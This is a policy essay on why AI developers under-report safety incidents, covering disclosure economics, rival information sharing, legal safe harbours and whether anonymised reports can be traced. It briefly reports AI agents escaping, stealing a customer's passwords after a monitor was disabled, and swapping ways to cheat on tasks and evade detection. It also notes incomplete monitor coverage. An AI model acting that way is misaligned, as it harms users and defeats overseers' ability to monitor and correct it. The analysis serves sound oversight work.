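Economists once had a more optimistic theory, that companies would disclose everything even if no law required it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers will assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product, and Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

Suppose six developers have safety records worth 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 to customers, who can check anything a developer publishes. If nobody publishes, customers assume each record is worth the average, 50, so the three best developers publish. The average for the three silent developers is now 20, so the one with 40 publishes too. The average for the last two is 10, so the one with 20 publishes. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the worst developer silent and customers able to infer that its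 record is worth 0.

It stops early if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Zhu sets out his model in a series of slides: disclosure reduces the firm's value by a cost c, and the manager withholds any news below some threshold x. Suppose that records are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and ignore Verrecchia's adjustment for risk. Customers then value a silent company at x/2, the average of everything below the threshold. A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing by publishing, so

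$$x - c = \frac{x}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = 2c$$

If disclosure costs 10, the worst fifth of companies therefore don't publish. At 25, the worst half don't, and at 50, no company does.

Ronald Dye found a different obstacle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model disclosure is free, but outsiders can't tell whether the company knows anything. A company with bad news can then hide among those that have no news. Let u be the chance that a company knows nothing. A company at the threshold has a record worth exactly the average of all the silent companies, including the ones that know nothing. With records spread evenly as before, this gives

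$$x = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{u}}{1 + \sqrt{u}}$$

If outsiders think there is a 25% chance that a company knows nothing, the threshold is 33, so a third of the companies that do know something stay silent. Even if that chance is only 4%, a sixth of them can stay silent.

Both obstacles apply to AI incidents. Disclosure is clearly costly. Dye's later paper, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. An incident report that leads to an investigation or a cancelled contract fits this definition even if it contains nothing a rival could copy.

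But Dye's first obstacle better explains why outsiders learn so little from a developer's silence. Developers often don't know what their own systems have done. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. OpenAI's staff also saw some of the signals that came before the Hugging Face attack but didn't understand them. When a developer reports nothing, it may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or hidden them.

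In both models, only the companies with better news disclose it. A voluntary scheme will therefore probably receive too many reports of mild incidents and successful defences, and too few of serious failures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal inadequate safeguards, which are the tests other developers most need to see.

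A regulator can make silence more informative by requiring each developer to state regularly how much of its activity it monitored and whether it found anything. If these statements cut the probability that outsiders assign to a company knowing nothing from 25% to 4%, the share of informed companies able to hide what they know would fall from a third to a sixth. A regulator can also punish a false statement more easily than silence.

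### The temptation not to look

A company that never finds an incident can't conceal it, so it usually can't incur the penalty for concealment. If the chance of exposure is 20% and the other amounts are as before, a company that doesn't look has an expected loss of $10 million (20% of $50 million). If it looks and finds the incident, concealing it is cheaper than disclosing it, but the expected loss is still $30 million (20% of $150 million). Looking has made the company $20 million worse off. Doubling the penalty widens this gap, because a company that finds the incident then expects to lose $50 million whether it discloses or conceals it.

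This calculation leaves out the main reason to look for faults, which is that a company can't fix one it hasn't found, and the next incident may be much more serious. But companies are still tempted not to look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and hide forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence.

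Higher penalties for concealment therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor that carries its own penalty. Lower disclosure costs encourage companies both to look for incidents and to report them. If disclosure cost only $5 million in this example, the company would do better to look for the incident and report it than to avoid finding out.

### When rivals share

Disclosing safety information to a regulator is a different decision from disclosing it to a competitor. Economists studied sharing between competitors after the US government encouraged industries to set up centres for exchanging information about cyberattacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that sharing lets a firm reach a given level of security for less money. But each firm does better still if it receives the other's information and withholds its own. Without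 some incentive to share, the firms break their agreement and spend too little on security. Even when they do share, each spends less on its own security, so they don't always end up safer.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added price competition and found that sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes. This is surprising, since close competitors seem to have the most to lose by helping each other. In their model, better security makes customers more willing to buy from either firm, which reduces the pressure to cut prices, and this helps firms most when price competition is fiercest. They also found that larger firms benefit more from sharing, and that sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other.

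Whether this applies to AI depends on how a rival's accident affects other developers. Suppose a company has learned a lesson that, if shared, would reduce a rival's chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. The accident would cost the company $300 million through new rules and lost trust in AI, but would bring it $200 million of business from the rival's customers. Sharing the lesson would then gain the company 10% of the difference, or $10 million, on average. If the accident would bring it $400 million of business instead, sharing would cost it $10 million on average. Competition therefore discourages sharing much more when customers respond to an accident by switching developers than when they respond by using less AI.

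Existing models of AI developers mostly concern races to build more capable systems. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a later model by Stafford and Trager in which developers share some amount of knowledge about the technology. The model uses a single quantity for that knowledge, so it doesn't separate a lesson about a failed safeguard, which a developer might share willingly, from a better training method, which the developer might keep secret.

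*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of catastrophe. Three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead, and they slow to the 69-month pace. This result concerns capabilities, but the assumption of shared risk also matters for safety lessons. No developer gains customers from a catastrophe that harms them all, so each has a selfish reason to help its rivals prevent one. That reason is much weaker for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

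The Frontier Model Forum's agreement fits this pattern because it covers threats to national security and public safety but leaves out most everyday failures. Fear of competition law may narrow sharing further, even if no regulator ever brings a case. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the labs that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny.

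### What developers have promised and done

Three studies have compared developers' records on sharing. The most systematic is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, one of which was to share information about safety risks with governments and each other. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

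The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. On information sharing, the results were:

- All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information.
- Nine showed that they shared information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks.
- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The perfect score for joining a forum means little. Every company earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, and the researchers found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there. The low score for sharing with governments may understate how much the companies shared. They hadn't promised to publish evidence of what they shared, so a company that briefed officials in private would have scored zero.

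*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studied companies' promises rather than their actions. It scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including whether the company commits to share information with industry peers and governments. A firm promise that specifies what the company will share, and with whom, scores higher than a statement that it "may" share something. The median score on this criterion was 25%. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75%, and Magic, a start-up, zero. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework. Sharing counts for only about 0.4% of a company's overall score, so a high overall score is almost no evidence of a strong commitment to share.

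The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in its 2025 AI Safety Index, using public documents and a survey. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it listed national rules that require providers to report unlawful content to the authorities, but these rules have little to do with catastrophic risks. In the survey, OpenAI described plans for responding to incidents and said it had used its ability to withdraw a model after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai said it had a protocol for reaching government agencies within 24 hours. These answers concern readiness to respond and don't show that either company shares lessons with its rivals.

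| Company | Showed non-public sharing with government (Wang and colleagues) | Score for promises to share (Stelling and colleagues) | Promise to notify government (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 90% | Yes, if a model needs stronger protection than its basic standard |
| OpenAI | Yes | 10% | None found |
| Google DeepMind | No (scored as Google) | 50% | "Aims" to, if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
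| Meta | No | 25% | None found |
| xAI | Not included | 25% | None found |

The last column leaves out the EU's Code of Practice, which commits all of these companies except Meta to report serious incidents.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest overall score for keeping its White House commitments, while Stelling and colleagues gave it one of the lowest scores for the information-sharing promises in its framework. The scores are compatible because Wang and colleagues credited an agreement that let the AI Safety Institute test OpenAI's models, while Stelling and colleagues looked only at the framework. A regulator shouldn't use either score alone to predict whether a company will report its next incident.

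All three studies are also out of date. The White House study ended three months before the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and the framework study used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Developers have disclosed far more since the Hugging Face attack, but almost always to victims, officials or the public. This is roughly what the decision rule predicts when victims and governments start searching their own logs, which makes exposure more likely. There is still little public evidence of what rivals tell each other. The Future of Life Institute said the details of how members use the Forum's agreement were unclear, and the Forum's 2026 brief gave no examples.

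Developers can also weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed in a draft framework to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it had changed the wording to "we may notify". A promise adds little to the penalty for concealment if the company can rewrite it within six months.

### Testing Kolt's proposals

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a reporting scheme to change these incentives. They identified four things that deter developers from disclosing: loss of commercial secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors won't take part. To test their proposals, suppose that the $50 million cost of disclosure consists of $20 million in legal costs, $20 million in lost customers and $10 million in lost commercial secrets.

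**Telling only the government the commercial details.** Governments would be told how a developer trains and uses its models. Other developers and independent experts would be told only about risks, incidents and safeguards, so incident reports sent to them would omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing and data. If this protected all $10 million of know-how, the threshold would fall from 33% to 27%. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a new way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

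A government could go further and keep the entire report secret. That would also save the developer the $20 million in lost customers and reduce the threshold to 13%, but no other developer would learn anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for outside experts who work inside a developer. If the experts publish less, developers may be more willing to admit them, but the public can't judge whether the developer fixed the problems they found. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) preferred tiered disclosure, which would share general lessons widely and keep sensitive detail for trusted technical bodies.

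**Removing the company's name.** Other developers would receive some reports without the company's name, but the government would still see it. If this worked perfectly, it would prevent the $20 million loss from customers leaving and lower the threshold to 20%. If readers could identify the company half the time, it would prevent only $10 million of that loss, and the threshold would be 27%. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations described in a report may reveal which company wrote it.

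Developers could all agree to report incidents before anyone knows whose will come first. This addresses the fear of disclosing alone, and each company can expect to benefit from what the others learn. But once a company has an incident, it faces the same choice as it would without the agreement, unless breaking its promise would bring a further loss. The agreement alone might therefore leave the threshold at 33%.

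Each developer would pay a bond when it joined and get the money back in stages if it took part in good faith. A developer caught hiding an incident would lose whatever had not yet been returned, so the bond adds to F. A $100 million bond would reduce the threshold to 50/250, or 20%. This seems the strongest of the voluntary proposals because it sets a financial penalty for breaking the joint commitment without needing a new law.

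However, repaying the bond weakens its effect. The threshold rises to 25% once a developer has recovered half its bond and returns to 33% once it has recovered all of it, so developers would have to keep topping up the bond. The bond would also have to be very large to prompt disclosure of incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. With a 5% chance of exposure, L and F together would have to exceed $1 billion, which would take a bond of more than $850 million. Someone must also decide what counts as good faith. If filing a few reports is enough, a company can file the harmless ones and recover its money.

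Kolt and colleagues would also share information only with developers that contribute it. This discourages free riding, because a company that shares nothing loses access to everyone else's lessons. But a company that reports nine minor incidents and hides a serious one still counts as a contributor. The others can exclude it only if they know it had more to share, which is the same difficulty Dye identified.

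If governments wrote the scheme into law, Kolt and colleagues would add safe harbours for companies that report and sanctions for those that misreport. A safe harbour that removed all $20 million in legal costs would lower the threshold to 20%. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, cites EU aviation rules, which already make reporting mandatory while reducing the risk to people who report through de-identification and non-punitive treatment.

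Combining several of these measures has a much larger effect. If a safe harbour removes the legal costs, rivals receive no commercial details, and removing names halves the loss of customers, disclosure costs $10 million. Adding a $100 million bond means that disclosure saves money whenever the chance of exposure is above 10/250, or 4%. A company that puts the chance at 2% would still save money by keeping quiet.

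## Writing legal protections for those who disclose

Lawyers use the term "safe harbour" for several protections. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its agent took a customer's passwords on 3 March, after an engineer switched off a monitor. A journalist wants to read the report, a second agency wants to fine the developer, and the customer wants compensation. Legislators can protect the developer in five ways, each of which blocks something different.

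| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, including exemption from public-records requests | Officials giving the report to the public | The agency's own use of the report, sharing with other agencies if the law allows it, and court orders |
| Limited-use rule | Officials using the report for listed purposes, such as fining the developer | Fines based on other evidence, and private lawsuits |
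| Waiver of penalties | A specified penalty, even if officials can prove the violation | Private lawsuits, and penalties from agencies that the waiver doesn't bind |
| Evidentiary privilege | The customer obtaining the report through a court or using it at trial | The lawsuit itself, and any evidence that exists apart from the report |
| No-admission statement | Anyone treating the act of reporting as a confession of fault | Use of the report's contents to prove fault |

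None of these five protections normally hides the underlying facts. Even if a privilege covers the report, the customer can ask a court for the logs of 3 March and question the engineer under oath. A waiver doesn't keep anything secret, but it's the only one of the five that helps a developer when officials already have all the evidence.

A narrow limited-use rule stops an agency from citing a report in a case against the developer, but the agency can still read the report, learn, for example, that something happened on 3 March, and demand that day's logs. A broader rule also bars evidence that the agency found by following leads in the report. Developers would trust the broader rule more, but officials might then have to prove that they would have found each piece of evidence without the report.

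### What the AI laws protect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of document from the state's public-records law: incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports from employees who assess or manage these risks. The Attorney General or Cal OES may still send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets or security, but they can still send the report. A copy held by a federal agency comes under federal records law, which has its own exemption for confidential business information.

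SB 53 has no limited-use rule, privilege, waiver or no-admission statement. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, but the law leaves all other rights and remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence.

One of those penalties may discourage candid reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. A developer that explains in an incident report that staff skipped a step in the framework gives the state evidence for that penalty. The law does protect some honest mistakes, since its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

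New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The official text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, including copies that the receiving office sends to other agencies. But the office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who enforces the act. It may consider the risks to trade secrets or security before sending them, whereas California's officials must consider those risks.

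The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) doesn't let victims sue over a violation of the act itself. It preserves their other legal claims, and developers can still argue that somebody else caused the harm. The office can write rules requiring more information after an incident. It could probably adopt a rule against using reports for certain purposes of its own, but creating a privilege in court would take legislation.

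In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice applies that article to information sent to the AI Office and adds that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". This statement appears in the recitals, which explain the Code's purpose, and doesn't stop the Commission from using a report's contents in a case against the developer. A national court hearing a victim's claim can also reach its own conclusion.

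act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from a network of law firms, doubts whether the no-admission principle will hold in practice. It compares the principle with the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Germany goes further for data breaches: authorities can't use a company's notice in proceedings to fine it unless the company agrees. The German rule shows that a legislature can make reporting mandatory and still limit how officials use the reports.

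A limited-use rule would matter more in the EU than in California, because the EU requires companies to reveal much more in their reports. The root-cause analysis in an EU report must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. A plaintiff's lawyer would otherwise need months and an expert witness to put this information together.

| Protection | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | EU, AI Act and Code |
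|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Exempt from state public-records requests | Exempt, including copies sent to other agencies | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Limited-use rule | None | None | None that bars enforcement |
| Waiver of penalties | None | None | None, though the Commission can consider Code commitments when it sets a fine |
| Evidentiary privilege | None | None | None |
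| No-admission statement | None | None | In the Code's recitals |

### What others could still obtain

Under California's law, the journalist in the example couldn't get the report from Cal OES but could interview the customer. The second agency could ask Cal OES for a copy or use its own legal powers to demand documents from the developer. It might also hear from an employee. According to Kodama and Chen, staff in California who manage these risks can take evidence of serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the law protects them from retaliation. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers.

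The customer could sue and ask the court to order the developer to hand over the report. An exemption from public-records requests doesn't prevent this, though the judge might keep the document out of the public file. The customer could also seek logs, internal messages and testimony. The developer could withhold confidential legal advice, but it couldn't withhold a fact just because it had told a lawyer. US courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it. But if the developer later fixes its monitor, federal courts bar the customer from using the fix to prove negligence.

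New product liability rules may make it easier for European victims to obtain evidence. The rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The rules compensate people, not companies, so they wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

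### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The US Congress created broad protections for sharing information about cyberattacks in 2015. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details such as the method an attacker used to get past a security control, and defensive measures against them. A company must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. It can then share the rest with other companies or the government under these protections:

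- Nobody can sue the company for sharing the information in the way the act allows.
- The public can't obtain it from the government through records requests.
- Federal, state and local governments can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement.
- Sharing it with the government doesn't give up trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

The first protection covers only the act of sharing, so a customer whose data was stolen can still sue the company for poor security. Federal agencies can also use the shared information to investigate certain serious crimes.

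Much of what AI developers need to tell each other falls outside the act. Hugging Face could have used it to share the commands and network addresses it recovered from the July attack. But the finding that OpenAI's agents kept going because of what they believed about a test's grader probably isn't a cyber threat indicator, though it may be more useful to other developers.

The act's protections have also been unreliable. Congress enacted them for ten years, and they lapsed after 30 September 2025. A funding law revived them in November for only 11 weeks, until 30 January 2026, and another extended them to 30 September 2026. A company relying on the act now has to check whether a later extension covers the day it shares. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a company deciding whether to spend a year building a system for sharing can't be sure that what it shares later will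 be.

The government's automated system lets participants exchange indicators in a form their computers can read and act on, but take-up has been disappointing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared by 93%. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns.

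The legal protections didn't change between 2020 and 2022, so they can't explain the fall. The fall shows that protection alone won't keep companies in a scheme if they get too little from it. The figures leave out sharing through private industry groups, which the act also protects, so they can't show whether companies share more in total than they would have without the act.

### The patient-safety privilege of 2005

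The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports of medical errors and near misses. Hospitals and doctors send them to patient safety organisations, which meet federal requirements, analyse the reports and advise on how to prevent similar errors. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain this material or use it in court, and the public can't request it from the government. Anyone who improperly reveals it can be fined.

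The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, bills or any other records that the hospital keeps for other purposes. A patient who received the wrong drug can still find out which drug it was and who gave it, but can't read the hospital's confidential analysis of why the mistake happened. In a criminal case, a judge can examine protected material privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

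The supreme courts of Kentucky, in 2014, and Florida, in 2017, refused to let hospitals withhold incident records that state law required them to create. Sending those records to a patient safety organisation didn't make them privileged. An AI law modelled on the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act would have the same difficulty, because California, New York and the EU all require incident reports. Legislators could extend the privilege to required reports. Alternatively, they could leave victims more evidence by requiring a short factual report and protecting a separate analysis of the causes.

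In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals found the work valuable, and most said the feedback had helped prevent further errors. But another federal law had given larger hospitals a reason to join, and the survey didn't measure how many errors hospitals would have reported without the privilege. The database meant to combine reports from across the country didn't publish results until 2019, 14 years after the act.

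### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia passed a limited-use rule in November 2024 for companies that voluntarily tell the government about cyber incidents. It covers information given to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who organises the government's response to major attacks. Similar protection applies to information given to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Officials can use the information to help the company and warn others, but regulators generally can't use it to investigate or penalise the company for breaking civil rules, and courts generally can't admit it as evidence against the company.

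The government says this rule isn't a safe harbour. A regulator can still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company, and the rule doesn't block criminal investigations. The company must still make any other reports the law requires, such as notifying the privacy regulator of a data breach.

The evidence that the rule increased disclosure is weak. The Signals Directorate responded to more than 1,200 cyber incidents in the year to June 2025, 11% more than the year before. But the rule applied for only about seven months of that year, and the number of attacks may have grown. The total also includes some incidents that the directorate found itself. A better test would compare how soon companies contacted officials, and how much they told them, before and after the rule took effect.

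The existing rule suits an organisation that has been attacked, but fits less well when a developer's own agent attacks somebody else, as happened in the Medicare case.

### Australia's plans for frontier AI

Piper Alderman lists six obligations in the binding rules that Australia announced on 10 November 2026. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
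- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The announcement promised "significant penalties" but gave no amounts, start date or definition of an incident.

The same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare break-in. One was to consider mandatory reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Another was to explore protections, similar to the existing limited-use rule, for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendation on protections, but has agreed only to explore them.

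In a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, a parliamentary committee had already recommended extending limited-use protection to information that a frontier AI company volunteers about unauthorised activity. The six obligations all reflect recommendations in that letter, but the announcement doesn't mention this one. The committee's full report was due by 30 November.

Once the planned law makes incident reports mandatory, a rule that protects only a developer who "volunteers" information would cover near misses but not the most serious reports. That might be a reasonable compromise, but only if Parliament chooses it deliberately. Parliament could instead protect the detailed analysis in a mandatory report, much as Germany protects the whole of a data-breach notice. The review also suggested considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. If those go ahead, developers will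 want to know which conduct loses protection before they tell officials anything.

### Buying immunity by confessing

Critics of safe harbours object that a company could harm people, confess, and escape the consequences. Generous protection can also weaken the company's reasons to avoid the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution costs a developer $3 million and cuts the chance of a serious violation by 5 percentage points. A violation would bring a $100 million penalty and $40 million in claims from victims.

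| Treatment of a company that reports | Expected saving from the precaution | Is it worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty, victims can sue | $7 million | Yes |
| Half the penalty, victims can sue | $4.5 million | Yes |
| No penalty, victims can sue | $2 million | No |
| Half the penalty, victims can't sue | $2.5 million | No |

In this example, the regulator can halve the penalty without discouraging the precaution, but only if victims can still sue. If the regulator removes the whole penalty, the precaution is no longer worth its cost to the company, even if victims can sue. The limit would be different with other amounts, but the general point holds as long as companies expect to report their violations.

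A privilege also harms victims when the protected report contains the only good account of what happened. A patient usually has a medical record and may remember the treatment. But someone harmed by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, and the developer might delete the logs before the victim finds a lawyer. GovAI recommends that reporting laws specify which data developers must preserve. Legislators should impose that duty before creating any privilege, or victims could lose both the report and the underlying evidence.

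Protections usually exclude crimes, deliberate violations, late or false reports, and repeated failures to fix the same problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency has applied most of these exclusions to companies that disclose pollution violations. Under its policy, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and usually correct it within 60. The agency can then waive the punitive part of the fine, but it still collects any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

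These exclusions answer most of the objection about penalties, but they do little for a victim who needs evidence, because an honest, prompt report about careless conduct would still qualify for a privilege. They are also hard to apply to AI. If OpenAI had promptly reported the early July break-in and its agents had then escaped again by another route, a regulator would have had to decide whether the second escape was a new fault or a failure to fix the old one. An agreed repair plan with dates would make that decision easier.

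A company could also try to earn protection for a serious violation by reporting a milder version of it. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalizing misreporting and using auditors approved by the regulator to help detect it.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because none of the three tested models provides good evidence of how much protection companies need. Regulators could start with near misses, since few victims would need those reports as evidence. They could measure how many reports contained new information, how soon each arrived and how many explained the cause. If the number of reports doubled but most described harmless events, the protection would have achieved little. Reports would have to stay protected after the pilot ended, as under the 2015 act, or companies would hesitate to take part.

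### A model clause

Congress has already combined several of these protections with a reporting duty, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs can't obtain a company's report, or documents it wrote solely to prepare the report, but they can still seek its other records. If a company fails to report and the federal cybersecurity agency has to subpoena the information, the agency can pass it to prosecutors and regulators. A clause for frontier AI could follow the same approach:

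1. **Who qualifies.** A developer qualifies if it reports within 72 hours of learning facts that give it good reason to believe a reportable event has happened. It must also answer follow-up questions truthfully and fix the problem by a date agreed with the regulator.
2. **Penalties.** The regulator halves the penalty for any violation that the report reveals. No agency may use the report itself as evidence to penalise the developer, but agencies may use evidence from other sources, including evidence they found because of the report.
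3. **Lawsuits.** Nobody may obtain the developer's analysis of the causes, or use it in a lawsuit, if the developer wrote it only for the regulator. The facts, logs and other records remain available.
4. **Victims.** The developer must tell every victim it can identify what happened and when. It must keep the relevant logs for five years.
5. **Confidentiality.** The public can't request the report from any agency. An agency that receives a copy must follow these same rules.
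6. **Fault.** Sending a report doesn't admit fault.
7. **Exclusions.** Parts 2 and 3 don't protect crimes, deliberate violations, late or false reports, or a developer that has repeatedly failed to fix the same problem.

Under part 2, agencies can follow leads from the report, because a ban would lead to long disputes about where each piece of evidence came from. In return, the developer gets a guaranteed reduction in the penalty, which is more certain than the protection a ban would offer.

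Suppose a developer learns on 3 March that its agent has taken a customer's passwords, and promptly reports it on 5 March. The developer had switched off the agent's monitor, which was careless but not deliberate wrongdoing and would normally bring a $10 million penalty. The regulator reduces this to $5 million once the developer has fixed the problem. The customer learns of the theft from the developer, can obtain the logs and can sue for its losses. The customer can't read the analysis that the developer wrote for the regulator, but can ask the developer's engineer in court why the monitor was off.

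**A late report.** The developer learns the same facts on 3 March but does not report them until 20 April, after a journalist has called. It pays the full $10 million, plus any penalty for reporting 45 days late. Agencies can use the report as evidence, and the customer can obtain the analysis. The report is still exempt from public-records requests, because publishing details of the weakness could help other attackers.

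A developer that misses the strict deadline has little reason to come forward on the fourth day. A smaller reduction, perhaps 20%, for late reports that arrive before anyone else raises the matter would preserve some incentive. It wouldn't have helped the late developer here, because the journalist called first.

This clause lowers the cost of disclosure only modestly. In the earlier example, disclosure cost a company $50 million, including $20 million in legal costs, and paid off if the chance of exposure was above 33%. Suppose penalties account for half of those legal costs, and protecting the analysis saves $2 million on lawsuits. The clause then saves $7 million in total, which lowers the threshold to 29%. A safe harbour that removed all the legal costs would lower it to 20%, but victims would lose their claims. Combining the clause with an increase in the penalty for concealment from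 $100 million to $150 million would lower the threshold to about 22% and leave victims free to sue.

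## Removing names from reports, and whether they can be traced back

Deleting a developer's name from an incident report achieves little if readers can still work out who wrote it, and they often can because very few companies train frontier models. The difficulty can be measured in bits of information, where each bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, but identifying one developer among six takes only log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so three facts that each rule out half the remaining candidates are more than enough.

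Six is an assumption. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as regulated developers and say there are others. The exact number matters little, because if twelve companies could have written the report, a reader would need only one more bit of information to identify which one did.

### What different readers already know

Removing names from a report may not hide who was involved if companies, victims or the press have already published details of the incident. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face described a July attack involving more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, and that OpenAI admitted its part days later. If a regulator then published an anonymous entry about a July intrusion of that size, anyone could match it to the earlier accounts by searching online.

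Journalists also have sources, and sometimes help from researchers. In late August 2026, researchers searching the internet for rogue agents found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents had used it as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* explains how the researchers traced the agents to OpenAI. About half had user names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly.

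None of these clues is conclusive alone, since anyone can choose a user name and Microsoft's cloud has many customers. But two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks. OpenAI said it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't been able to review.

Rivals are the readers who most need the lessons in a report, but they also have an advantage over both groups in tracing it. A rival knows which incidents were its own, so it starts with five candidates instead of six. It may also run similar tests, hire the same outside evaluators and employ people who used to work for the other developers, so it can recognise an unusual set-up that would mean nothing to a journalist.

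Former staff may remember the incident, and removing details from the report doesn't help much against that. The field is small, so someone who knows about an incident at one organisation can easily end up at another that reads about it. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, one contributor has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. There is no suggestion that any of them has revealed anything.

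### How two details can identify a company

Suppose all six developers are equally likely to have written a report, so each starts at 17%. The report mentions a detail that would appear with probability 0.8 if developer A had written it, and with probability 0.1 if any of the others had. Bayes' rule gives the chance that A wrote it:

$$P(A \mid \text{detail}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.8}{1.3} \approx 62\%$$

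The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. A second detail of the same kind, independent of the first, gives

$$P(A \mid \text{two details}) = \frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.69} \approx 93\%$$

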